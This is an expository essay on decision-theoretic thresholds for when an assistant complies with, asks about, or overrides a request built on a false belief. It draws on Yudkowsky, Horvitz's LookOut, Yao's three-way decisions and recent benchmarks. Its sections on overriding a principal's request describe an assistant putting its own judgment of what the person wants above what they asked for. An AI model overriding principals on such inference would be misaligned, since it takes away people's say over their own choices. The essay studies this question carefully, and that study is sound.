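# When an assistant should comply, ask or correct: decision-theoretic models

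## A request that rests on a mistake

An assistant, whether a friend, a pharmacist or a computer program, may have reason to think that someone would not want what they asked for if they knew the facts. The assistant can do as asked, check first, or do what the person would have asked for with better information. Any of these can turn out badly. Formal models from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, compare how often each option turns out badly and how bad the results are.

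*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives a small example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Replying that Fred chose box A and got it seems to Yudkowsky to miss the problem, which he describes in several ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen differently, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and not box A as such, and he would have chosen box B had he known one simple fact.

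The example has three parts that we don't separate in everyday talk: what Fred asks for (box A), what he believes (that the diamond is in it) and what he wants (the diamond). His request depends on both his belief and his want, so a false belief can make the request mistaken without changing what he wants. The economist Harsanyi gives a medical example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has pneumonia and prefers a drug that doesn't work against his type of it, because he thinks it is the best one. Harsanyi calls this preference mistaken and contrasts it with Ron's informed preference, which is the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol. We can say that he wants what is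 in the bottle, but only because of his error, or that he wants gin and is wrong about how to get it. Either way, Williams holds, he has no reason to drink the petrol, though he thinks he does.

A request is mistaken if the principal (the person on whose behalf the assistant acts) would not have made it had they known the relevant facts, and sound if they would still have made it. Only relevant facts count because many false beliefs do no harm. Fred may think box A is oak when it is pine, but want it just as much if he knew the truth. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026), a project on household assistance, works on this principle. It stays silent about a man's false belief about where the apple is until the belief stops him from finding it, and then fetches the apple from the refrigerator.

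Nobody can directly observe what Fred would have asked for. Harsanyi makes the same point about informed preferences, which he treats as theoretical constructs. Nor can an observer always infer what someone wants from their behaviour. In one test from *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020), a person reaches for a box. If they missed an earlier event and hold a false belief, they are reaching for the wrong box and a helper should hand them another. If they watched everything, they want the box they are reaching for so they can throw it away.

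### Mistakes, ambiguities and differences of value

A mistaken request can be clear, unlike an ambiguous one, which has several readings. If Fred faces the assistant across a table and asks for "the left-hand box", the assistant cannot tell whose left he means, but Fred can resolve the ambiguity by saying which he meant. If he instead asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there, asking which box he wants will only get the sincere answer "box A". To ask a useful question, the assistant has to ask about his purpose or include the missing fact, as in "The diamond is in box B; do you still want A?"

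An experiment on AI agents gives some sign that the difference matters in practice. In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could already solve and planted one of four faults in the instructions: an unclear goal, a false premise, a missing or wrong detail, or ambiguous wording. They then compared agents that could question a simulated user with agents that could not. On operating-system and database tasks, being able to ask raised success by about 15 percentage points on average when the wording was ambiguous and by about 8 when a premise was false, and the gain was smaller for false premises in all seven models. The true gap may well be wider, because the simulated user had access to the original, correct intent and could steer the agent back to it, which a person who believes the false premise cannot do.

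Disagreements about value don't involve a mistake about the facts. Suppose Fred knows that box A is empty and wants it for its carving, while the assistant thinks any sensible person would take the diamond. Fred's request is sound, so the assistant would not be correcting a mistake by handing him box B. The literature on paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) makes the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a "weak" paternalist, who may interfere with mistakes about facts but not with mistakes about values. A weak paternalist may stop a man from jumping out of a window if he expects to float to the ground, but not if he wants to jump because he thinks spontaneity is important.

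The distinction is less clear when the principal has heard the fact and rejects it. Yudkowsky considers a Fred who refuses even to discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. His request is mistaken by the definition above, because being told a fact is not the same as knowing it. Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks that a human helper should accept it when a friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling. He does not extend the rule to a wish-granting genie, whose obedience could kill. So even when a request is certainly mistaken, whether anyone may override it depends partly on how reliable the helper is and how much harm the wish would do.

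### Three responses, and how each goes wrong

Complying means doing what the principal literally asked, so if the request is mistaken, Fred gets an empty box. Language models often fail in this way, and not always from ignorance. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task such as a writing assignment. Among the models from late 2025, GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The task framing included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly doing as they were told. But in a smaller model whose internals the researchers examined, a measure of surprise at the false words was nearly the same in both conditions. That model seems to have registered the error and complied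 anyway, which suggests that the fault was more in choosing the response than in detecting the mistake.

An assistant overrides, or corrects, a request when it does what the principal would have chosen had they known the facts, instead of what they asked for. This is the right response to Fred in the original example, but it would be wrong if he wanted box A for its own sake, because the assistant would have misjudged what he wanted and he would not get the box he asked for.

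Asking means putting a question to the principal before acting. It fails in a smaller but frequent way when Fred knew exactly what he was doing and the assistant interrupted him for nothing. Under OpenAI's rule for its own models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, the assistant should weigh the time a trivial question wastes against the harm of a wrong assumption, which may lead to something hard to undo, such as a payment or a message for a spouse that goes to an ex. Asking can also fail when the question misses the real problem. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had software experts read 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the opening instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The agents carried out 22 of these instructions literally. In 16 they asked for clarification but stayed within the user's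 mistaken picture of the problem, and in only 9 they saw the gap and acted on it. The sample included only sessions of more than eight turns, which probably makes trouble look more common than it is across all sessions.

Yudkowsky's list of options is longer. Telling Fred where the diamond is, or opening the boxes for him, amounts to asking, since it interrupts him and leaves the decision to him. Letting him take the empty box so that he learns to choose more carefully is a form of complying. Quietly moving the diamond into box A is different because it gives Fred both what he asked for and what he wanted, and it does no harm if he only cared about the box. An assistant that has such an option should usually take it, which removes the dilemma. The models deal with cases where no such option exists.

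### Probability and expected loss

The choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad each error would be. The models use p for the assistant's degree of confidence, between 0 and 1 and given all its evidence, that the request is mistaken. In Yudkowsky's version, the assistant knows both where the diamond is and what Fred wants, so p is 1. The problem becomes harder, and more like real ones, if the assistant knows where the diamond is but not why Fred wants box A.

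Bayes's rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move p. Suppose a hundred people ask for box A, fifty because they want the diamond and fifty because they want the box itself. Without further evidence, p is 0.5. Fred then asks the way to a jeweller. Suppose forty of the fifty who want the diamond would ask that, and ten of the fifty who want the box. Of the fifty people who would ask, forty want the diamond, so p rises to 0.8. The evidence was four times as likely if the request was mistaken as if it was sound, so the odds of a mistake rose from even to four to one. Finding such figures for a real assistant is a separate and harder problem.

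For the second part, the models assign each bad outcome a number, called a loss. L_C is the loss from complying with a mistaken request, L_O is the loss from overriding a sound one, and c is the loss from asking one question, including the interruption. For Fred, let L_C = 10, L_O = 30 and c = 2. Only the proportions matter, so doubling all three numbers changes no decision.

| | Request is mistaken (Fred wants the diamond) | Request is sound (Fred wants box A) |
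|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0 |
| Override | 0 | 30 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row assumes that Fred's answer makes clear which box is right and that the assistant then hands over that box. The expected loss of a response is the average of its losses, each weighted by its probability, and the rule is to choose the response with the lowest expected loss. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 5 for complying (half of 10), 15 for overriding (half of 30) and 2 for asking. At p = 0.8, after the remark about the jeweller, it is 8 for complying, 6 for overriding and still 2 for asking. Asking is best both times, but if the assistant couldn't reach Fred, the remark would change the best response from handing over box A to handing over box B. A threshold is a value of p at which the best response changes, and it depends on the losses.

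Setting L_O at three times L_C is a judgment call, made because a wrongly overridden Fred loses his say in the matter as well as the box. Theories that count autonomy among the good things in a person's life, as some described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do, can include that second loss in L_O. Kantian views are harder to fit in, because many of them hold that denying an adult their own decision, however mistaken, treats them merely as a means to their own good, and that no quantity of diamonds makes up for this. L_O then has no upper limit, which rules out overriding. Someone who holds such a view can still use the rest of the arithmetic to decide between complying and asking.

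### Models written for ambiguity

Most of the formal work on when an assistant should ask deals with ambiguous requests. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, consider requests such as "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget and the departure time. Their assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean, works out how well each possible action would serve each of them, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty c per question. They maximise expected benefit, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss as in the table above. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use much the same framework but also allow for the user correcting the assistant after it has acted.

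In both models the user's intent is hidden, and the assistant predicts the user's answers from it. Neither model represents the user's false beliefs separately. That is harmless when Fred says "the left-hand box". But when he is mistaken, he intends to get the diamond and still answers "box A" when asked which box, so an assistant that treats his answer as plain evidence of what would serve him grows more confident in the wrong action. Ruan and colleagues distinguish the request, the belief behind it and the true state of affairs. They describe inferring the belief from the user's words and behaviour as an application of Bayes's rule, but only as a way of thinking about the task, not as something their systems calculate. They observe that earlier work often treats the user as a reliable source. Benchmarks have had a similar slant, and only one of the sixteen earlier benchmarks that Bao and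 colleagues compare with their own includes false premises.

The comparison of expected losses works the same way whatever makes an action wrong, so it applies to Fred if p is the probability that his request rests on a mistake rather than the probability that the assistant misread it. The value of asking a question carries over less easily, because the person who answers may hold the belief that is in doubt. The results of each model in the following sections therefore apply to Fred only if they still hold when the person answering may be mistaken.

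## How likely it is that the request is mistaken

When Fred asks for box A, the assistant knows only what he said, so to estimate p, the probability that his request is mistaken, it has to infer what he wants and what he believes. The usual method starts by working out what Fred would ask for given each possible combination of goal and belief. If he wants the diamond and thinks it is in box A, he will ask for box A. He will also ask for box A if he wants the box itself, whatever he thinks is inside. If he wants the diamond and knows it is in box B, he will ask for box B unless he misspeaks. The assistant then uses Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the request it heard.

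Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because it runs a model of how people plan backwards. With g for the goal, b for the belief and r for the request, the rule is:

P(g, b | r) ∝ P(r | g, b) × P(g, b)

P(g, b) is how likely the pair was before the request, and P(r | g, b) is how likely someone with that goal and belief is to make the request. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies the two numbers for every pair, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. To find the probability of a belief alone, it adds up that belief's probabilities over all the goals Fred might have. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer formula of this kind, which also covers what the person has observed and what they believed earlier.

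### Fred's request in numbers

Suppose 100,000 people are in Fred's position and the assistant is certain that the diamond is in box B. In this made-up example, 95% of them want the diamond and 5% want box A itself. Of those who want the diamond, 30% wrongly think it is in box A. The other 70% know where it is, but 2% of these ask for box A by accident. Box A therefore gets 28,500 requests from people with a false belief, 1,330 from people who misspoke and 5,000 from people who want the box. The first group would take their request back if they knew where the diamond was, and the second would if they realized what they had said. That makes 29,830 mistaken requests out of 34,830, so p is about 0.86.

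Most of this confidence comes from the starting figures. Before anyone makes a request, 28.5% of people want the diamond but are misinformed about where it is, and 5% want the box. Among those who ask for box A, the shares are 82% and 14%. The request rules out nearly everyone who wants the diamond and knows where it is, but it doesn't help distinguish a false belief from an unusual goal, because both make the request equally likely. The ratio of misinformed people to people with the unusual goal therefore stays at 5.7 to 1. If 20% of people wanted the box instead of 5%, the same request would give a p of only 0.56.

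An assistant that never considers odd goals will therefore be overconfident. *AutoToM* has a language model propose the possible goals and beliefs and estimate their probabilities. It then scores each candidate model of the person by how certain the answer is, minus a penalty for complexity. In Fred's case that score would favour the wrong model. Leaving out the people who want the box makes the model simpler and raises the probability that Fred thinks the diamond is in box A from 86% to 96%, without any new evidence about him.

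### Why watching for longer may not help

Observing more of a person's behaviour is not enough by itself to show what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a man who walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that takes him towards a closed noodle shop. He may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or he may have known and taken the long route to avoid being tempted by a doughnut shop. In their model, the walk fits best with a strong liking for noodles if he was confident that the shop was open. If he did not think it was open, how much he likes noodles makes no difference to the prediction. So an assistant can't estimate what he likes without also estimating what he believed.

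Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the walk in their own words, and the three explanations people favoured most were also the three the model ranked highest. This is good evidence that people reason about belief and preference together, but weaker evidence that they reason correctly, since nobody could check the explanations against what the imaginary man wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never be enough to determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a goal plus a "planner", meaning whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including false beliefs and biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. Fred's request fits a misinformed man who wants the diamond, a man whose only goal is to say "box A",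 and a man who wants box B but always does the opposite of what would get it. Even knowing how Fred would act in every situation would not rule these out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, and some are simpler. The assistant needs an assumption about people that it did not get from watching them, such as that they usually ask for whatever they think will get them what they want. Fred's figures contain that assumption. The assumption is not arbitrary. People often agree on when someone else has made a mistake, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that humans share assumptions of this kind.

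Economists face the same limit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences from choices and conclude that choices alone are not enough to determine both preferences and beliefs. Researchers can infer beliefs when they already know the goal, as with tennis players serving to win. An assistant similarly knows the goal if Fred has told it that he is looking for a diamond. This rules out the 5% who want the box, so a request for box A is almost certainly a mistake, provided the assistant is right about where the diamond is.

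### Evidence that separates the explanations

p depends heavily on what Fred has seen, because that affects his beliefs but not what he wants. Suppose someone moved the diamond from box A to box B this morning. If Fred was out of the room, perhaps 90% of diamond-seekers in his place would still think it was in box A, and p is 0.94. If he watched the move, perhaps only 1% would, and p falls to 0.36, because most people who ask for box A after watching the diamond leave it want the box itself.

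The system in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* uses this kind of evidence. It tracks people and objects on camera and assumes that people keep believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise. It correctly answered 94% of 100 questions about single-camera scenes, compared with 46% for guessing, and was about as accurate for false beliefs as for true ones. In harder scenes with four cameras and many similar cups, it got 81% right, compared with 39% for guessing.

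It doesn't weigh goals against beliefs, however. In the reaching test, it always offers a different object to someone with a false belief. This works in staged scenes where everyone who is misinformed wants the ordinary thing, but it would offer Fred the wrong object if he had missed the move and wanted box A for its carving.

The person's other words and actions help the assistant infer the goal. If Fred arrives holding an empty ring setting, he probably wants the diamond, and if he measures box A with a tape, he probably wants the box. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) combines both kinds of evidence by treating people's words and actions as results of the same hidden goal. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), people watched a character solve a puzzle with doors and keys, and judged what it wanted and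 believed. A model that inferred goals, beliefs and plans together matched their judgements much better than models that left out the character's mind or its plans.

The model also needs to allow for slips and poor planning, or the assistant will mistake a blunder for a preference. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, simulate people who can confuse similar goals, look only a few steps ahead and sometimes take unintended steps. In one puzzle, a character wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck. People watching inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, and so did the model. An older model, which allowed only random errors in single steps, assigned a lower probability to the red gem at that moment and a higher one to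 a yellow gem that the character could reach without keys. Over 16 such sequences, the new model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 people.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models one common source of false beliefs, a faulty memory. Its simulated user chooses sensibly given what they believe, but bases those beliefs on a record of the past that decays and changes. For example, someone who has forgotten where they put their phone will search several unlikely places, and each choice makes sense given what they remember. An assistant can use this model to infer the state of a user's memory from their actions. It keeps many guesses about how bad the user's memory is and what they now remember, and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the user's latest move. In a simulated maze, the assistant found the right level of forgetfulness in under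 100 steps. It could then judge whether the user needed a small reminder or direct advice on where to go.

That would be useful if Fred once knew about the move and has forgotten it. But the assistant in the maze already knew how the maze worked, what the user was trying to do and what kind of forgetting to look for. The users were also simulated with the same model that the assistant used to understand them. The result shows that the calculation is feasible, but real people may forget in ways that the model does not include.

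### When the assistant may be the one in error

So far the assistant has been certain that the diamond is in box B. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 10% chance the diamond is in box A. As before, whichever box the diamond is in, 70% of the people who want it know where it is, 30% think it is in the other box, and 2% of those who know misspeak. For 100,000 people, the requests for box A now divide as follows.

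| Who asks for box A | Diamond in B (90,000 people) | Diamond in A (10,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Want the diamond, think it is in A | 25,650 (mistaken) | 6,517 (sound) |
| Want the diamond, know it is in B, misspeak | 1,197 (mistaken) | 0 |
| Want box A itself | 4,500 (sound) | 500 (sound) |
| All | 31,347 | 7,017 |

Of the 38,364 requests for box A, 26,847 are mistaken, so p falls from 0.86 to 0.70. The probability that the assistant is wrong about the diamond rises from 10% to about 18%. Fred's request is evidence about the world as well as about Fred, because people who want the diamond ask for box A more often when the diamond is really there. Here they do so often enough that the request roughly doubles the odds that the assistant has made the mistake. (Theorems about when a machine should obey use the same reasoning to treat an order as evidence of what the person prefers.)

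The better informed people usually are, the more a request that conflicts with the assistant's belief should make it doubt that belief. If only 5% of diamond-seekers had the wrong box in mind instead of 30%, a request for box A would raise the chance that the assistant is wrong to 47%, and p would be only 0.30. Similarly, a pharmacist who gets a strange prescription from a careful specialist should reread the patient's notes before deciding that the specialist made a mistake. These figures assume that the assistant's 10% estimate of its own chance of error is correct. An assistant that is wrong more often than it thinks will overestimate p.

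Robots that track human beliefs often skip this step. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares its own map of a room with the map it thinks a person has in mind. If an object on its own map is too far from any similar object on the person's map, it counts the person as wrong. That is reasonable when the robot has just seen the object and the person has not, but when the person saw it last, the robot's map may be out of date.

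### False beliefs that change nothing

The probability that Fred has a false belief differs from p, the probability that his request is mistaken. Suppose 30% of the people who want the box also think, wrongly, that it contains the diamond. Their requests are sound, because they would ask for box A anyway. In the original example, only 5% of people want the box, so the two probabilities are almost equal. But if half of all people wanted the box, 46% of those asking for it would have a false belief about the diamond, and only 24% would be making a mistaken request. A false belief matters to the assistant only if it changes which action is best for the person, given what they want.

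Several robot systems correct a person's mistaken belief only if it affects the task. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) checks whether a difference between the human's beliefs and its own would change an action's effects. If so, it passes on facts until the remaining errors no longer affect the plan. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* lists every object the person seems to be wrong about, then uses a language model to pick out the ones that matter for the task and mentions only those.

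*MindHelper*, the household project whose robot keeps quiet about a false belief until it gets in someone's way, measured how hard this is. General-purpose models were nearly always silent when they should have been, but largely because they rarely spoke at all. One of them, OneThinker, did nothing in any episode. When a person did need help, none of these models stepped in at the right time in more than about 12% of cases. The researchers' own system, which keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are, did so in about 36% and still stayed silent in 99.9% of the cases that called for silence. The system completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4, the best of the general models, and it completed none when the record of beliefs was removed. These models are no longer the latest, but the result shows that correct silence is a poor measure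 on its own, because an assistant that never helps would score well on it.

### From inferring a belief to acting on it

Ruan and colleagues define a belief-reality mismatch as a case where a user's assumption is relevant to the task and conflicts with reality. In their example, a programmer sees an error about a missing software package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. Reinstalling the package would fulfill the request but would not fix the error.

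In the coding sessions they studied from the SWE-Chat collection, 24 of the 47 faulty instructions were incomplete, 14 were incorrect and 9 were both. Only the 23 that were at least partly incorrect clearly resemble Fred's request, since a person can leave out a detail without believing anything false. The experts traced 25 of the 47 to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise. They found that following the instruction literally would not have finished the job in any of the 47 cases, and in 19 it could not have met the real requirements at all.

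The agents saw and acted on only 19.1% of these faults, but the experts who judged them could read the whole session, so some of the faults they found may have been hard to see at the start.

To test whether models can do better, Ruan and colleagues built *BASIS*, a set of 390 cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences, each containing a request that rests on a false belief. In one condition, the models were simply asked to help, and answered questions about the user's beliefs and background separately. In the other, they were asked to infer the beliefs and background first and use them in the solution. With the same information about the case, the second instruction raised GPT-5.6-Sol's average solution score by 13.04 points out of 100, to 37, and Qwen3.8-27B's by 11.61 points, to 31. The other four models gained about 2 to 6 points. When asked to reason step by step,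 with no mention of the user's beliefs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26, so the benefit did not come just from thinking for longer.

Conversation history helped more than the instruction did. GPT-5.6-Sol's average solution score rose from 37 to 68 when it could also read ten turns of the user's earlier conversation. We would expect this from the arithmetic of Fred's case, since a single request fits several explanations and a history can rule some of them out. But the history also contains clues about the real problem, not only about what the user thinks, and these may account for part of the gain.

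The size of these gains is uncertain. A language model wrote the false beliefs, the requests and the conversations, and another model helped to filter them, so the simulated users may reveal their mistakes more clearly than real people do. Human raters found the cases plausible, but they could still be unusually easy. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested and one of the two that gained most. It agreed with human graders on 83% to 87% of a sample of 300, so a large bias towards its own answers is unlikely, but a bias of a few points is still possible.

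A more serious limit for estimating p is that every case in the benchmark contains a mistake. Telling a model to look for the user's false belief is therefore always appropriate, and the benchmark would not penalize a model that suspected every user of being mistaken. Some real users in Fred's position do want box A, and the benchmark cannot measure how often the same instruction would lead a model to correct them.

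## Thresholds for complying, asking and overriding

Suppose first that the assistant cannot reach Fred and has to hand over one box or the other. The expected loss is p × L_C if it complies and (1 − p) × L_O if it overrides. Overriding is better when the second number is smaller than the first, which happens when

p > L_O / (L_C + L_O)

With L_C = 10 and L_O = 30, this threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. An assistant that is certain the diamond is in box B puts p at 0.86. Complying then has an expected loss of 8.6 and overriding one of 4.2, so it should hand over box B. An assistant that allows a 10% chance of being wrong about the diamond puts p at 0.70. The expected losses are now 7 and 9, so it should hand over box A. Whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.75, the assistant should comply even though the request is probably mistaken, because wrongly overriding is three times as bad as wrongly complying.

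The assistant should override when the odds of a mistake are greater than L_O to L_C, which is three to one here. Since new evidence multiplies the odds, the assistant can use this form of the rule to work out how much more evidence it would need. At p = 0.70 the odds are seven to three, so a clue about 1.3 times as likely if Fred is mistaken as if he wants the box would justify overriding. Seeing Fred glance at a jeweller's catalogue might be such a clue.

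### Adding a question

Now suppose Fred is in the next room and that a question always gets a true answer. (Real answers are less reliable, which changes what a question is worth.) Asking costs c = 2 whether or not the request is mistaken. Complying is better than asking when p × L_C is less than c, and overriding is better than asking when (1 − p) × L_O is less than c. This gives two thresholds:

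- comply if p is below c / L_C, which is 2/10, or 0.20
- override if p is above 1 − c / L_O, which is 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93

Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between the two thresholds, a range called the ask region. Both 0.70 and 0.86 are in this region, so the assistant should ask Fred in either case, even though the doubt reversed its decision when he couldn't be reached. If Fred was out of the room when someone moved the diamond, p is 0.94 and overriding is best, with an expected loss of 1.8 compared with 2 for asking. If the expected loss from asking were 1.5, the upper threshold would be 0.95 and the assistant should ask.

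Each threshold depends on only one of the two errors. The lower threshold separates complying from asking, so the loss from a wrong override doesn't affect it. The upper threshold separates asking from overriding, so it doesn't depend on L_C, the loss from wrongly complying.

An ask region exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one. Rearranging c / L_C < 1 − c / L_O gives

c < L_C × L_O / (L_C + L_O)

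which is 300/40, or 7.5, for Fred. The same number appears in the two-way choice. At p = 0.75, complying and overriding both have an expected loss of 7.5, and at every other value of p the better of the two does less harm than that. A true answer can therefore never save more than 7.5, and a question that costs more is never worth asking.

| Cost of a question (c) | Comply if p is below | Override if p is above |
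|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 8 (never ask) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### Horvitz's model and the LookOut assistant

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out thresholds of this kind for software that offers help. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start an action. The paper's example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on this probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

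The model starts with two possible states of the user and two possible actions. The user either has the goal G (to schedule something) or does not, and the software either takes the action A or does not. Each of the four combinations has a utility, a measure of how good the outcome is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ¬ for "not", and q for the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

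acting: q × u(A,G) + (1 − q) × u(A,¬G)

not acting: q × u(¬A,G) + (1 − q) × u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph with the probability of the goal along the bottom, each expected utility is a straight line. The line for acting starts low, because unwanted help is a nuisance, and rises as the goal becomes more likely. The line for not acting starts high and falls. They cross at a threshold probability, and the software should act only to the right of it. Setting the two expressions equal gives its value:

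threshold = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The first bracket is the harm done by acting when the user doesn't want it, and the last is the good done by acting when they do. Both can change with the user's situation. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted calendar is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. Being in a hurry lowers it, because the user loses more if wanted help doesn't appear. A bigger screen also lowers it, because an unneeded window covers less of what the user is looking at.

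Horvitz then adds a third line for dialog, which means asking about the user's goal. If the user does not have the goal, a question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action. If they do have it, being asked first is usually worse than just getting what they want. The dialog line therefore tends to be above the action line at the left of the graph and below it at the right. If it also passes above the point where the other two lines cross, there are two thresholds instead of one, the first between doing nothing and asking, and the second between asking and acting.

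LookOut got its probabilities from a text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier continued learning from which messages led the user to open the calendar. In one mode an animated character asked the question aloud, and if the user was too busy to answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The system came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly, which Horvitz points out implicitly assumes some set of utilities. He reports measurements of how long users read a message before they wanted the calendar, but no test of whether the thresholds led to good choices. The paper is therefore better evidence that the method can run in a working product than that it helps people.

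LookOut decided whether to offer help that nobody had requested, whereas Fred has made a request. To apply the model to Fred's case, let G stand for "the request is mistaken", so that acting means overriding the request and not acting means complying with it. We can convert Fred's losses to utilities by dividing each by 30 and subtracting the result from 1. Handing over the right box without asking then has a utility of 1, complying with a mistaken request 0.67, overriding a sound one 0, and asking 0.93. The threshold formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.33), which is 0.75 again.

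The same formulas apply to requests, but LookOut's settings would not suit them. When LookOut acted wrongly, the user could close the window it had opened. When an assistant wrongly overrides Fred, he doesn't get what he asked for, and he may not find out until he opens the box. The gap between L_O and L_C is therefore probably larger for requests than for offers. LookOut's question was also easier to answer, since people generally know whether they want to make an appointment, whereas Fred may base his answer on his false belief.

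### Yao's three-way decisions

The computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed the same structure in a theory of classification. A "three-way decision" accepts that an object belongs to a class, rejects it, or defers until there is more information. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) sets out the general version, which has six losses, one for each action in each state. For Fred, the class is "mistaken requests", so accepting means overriding, deferring means asking and rejecting means complying.

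| | Request is mistaken | Request is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Override (accept) | λ_PP = 0 | λ_PN = L_O = 30 |
| Ask (defer) | λ_BP = c = 2 | λ_BN = c = 2 |
| Comply (reject) | λ_NP = L_C = 10 | λ_NN = 0 |

The upper threshold α and the lower threshold β are:

α = (λ_PN − λ_BN) / [(λ_PN − λ_BN) + (λ_BP − λ_PP)]

β = (λ_BN − λ_NN) / [(λ_BN − λ_NN) + (λ_NP − λ_BP)]

With Fred's losses, α = 28 / (28 + 2) = 0.93, which simplifies to 1 − c / L_O, and β = 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.20, which simplifies to c / L_C. The threshold γ, which ignores the option of deferring, is 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that γ lies between the other two when β is below α. However, β can exceed α even when the loss from asking is smaller than the loss from either error. If asking carries a loss of 8, then β = 0.80 and α = 0.73, so there is no value of p at which the assistant should ask.

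The six losses can represent a case that the simpler formulas leave out, since Fred may mind a question less when it saves him from an empty box than when he knew what he was doing. Suppose the loss from asking is 1 when the request is mistaken and 3 when it is sound. The ask region then runs from 0.25 to 0.96 instead of from 0.20 to 0.93. The assistant should therefore have slightly stronger evidence of a mistake before it asks, and be closer to certain before it overrides.

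Liu and colleagues apply the formulas to oil exploration, where a company can invest in a field, investigate further or stay out. They assign revenues and costs to eight types of oilfield and calculate two thresholds for each. By these thresholds, if the probability of oil is 0.35 everywhere, the company should invest in two of the fields, investigate three and stay out of three. Probability alone therefore doesn't determine the right action, so an assistant's reported confidence isn't enough to decide what it should do. Liu and colleagues say that estimating the losses is a main difficulty in applying the theory, and their own figures are illustrative.

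*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies Yao's approach to a robot that can carry out, question or refuse an instruction. The operator chooses the losses. Derner calls the underlying rule classical and traces it to Horvitz's work and to the reject option, an older idea from pattern recognition.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an example, which incurs a fixed loss. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. In the usual version, every wrong label has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule for two labels: answer "positive" if its probability is above 1 − c, answer "negative" if it is below c, and decline in between. These are Fred's thresholds with L_C and L_O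 both set to 1. The 2020 paper also assumes that c is less than 0.5, which is the condition for an ask region when both errors have a loss of 1.

With more than two labels, the assistant should give the most probable one only if its probability is above 1 − c. Suppose Fred certainly wants his diamond, which is in one of three boxes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all wrong boxes are equally bad. If asking is a fifth as bad as choosing a wrong box, c is 0.2 and the assistant needs a probability above 0.8 to act without asking. The most probable box has a probability of only 0.5, so the assistant should ask.

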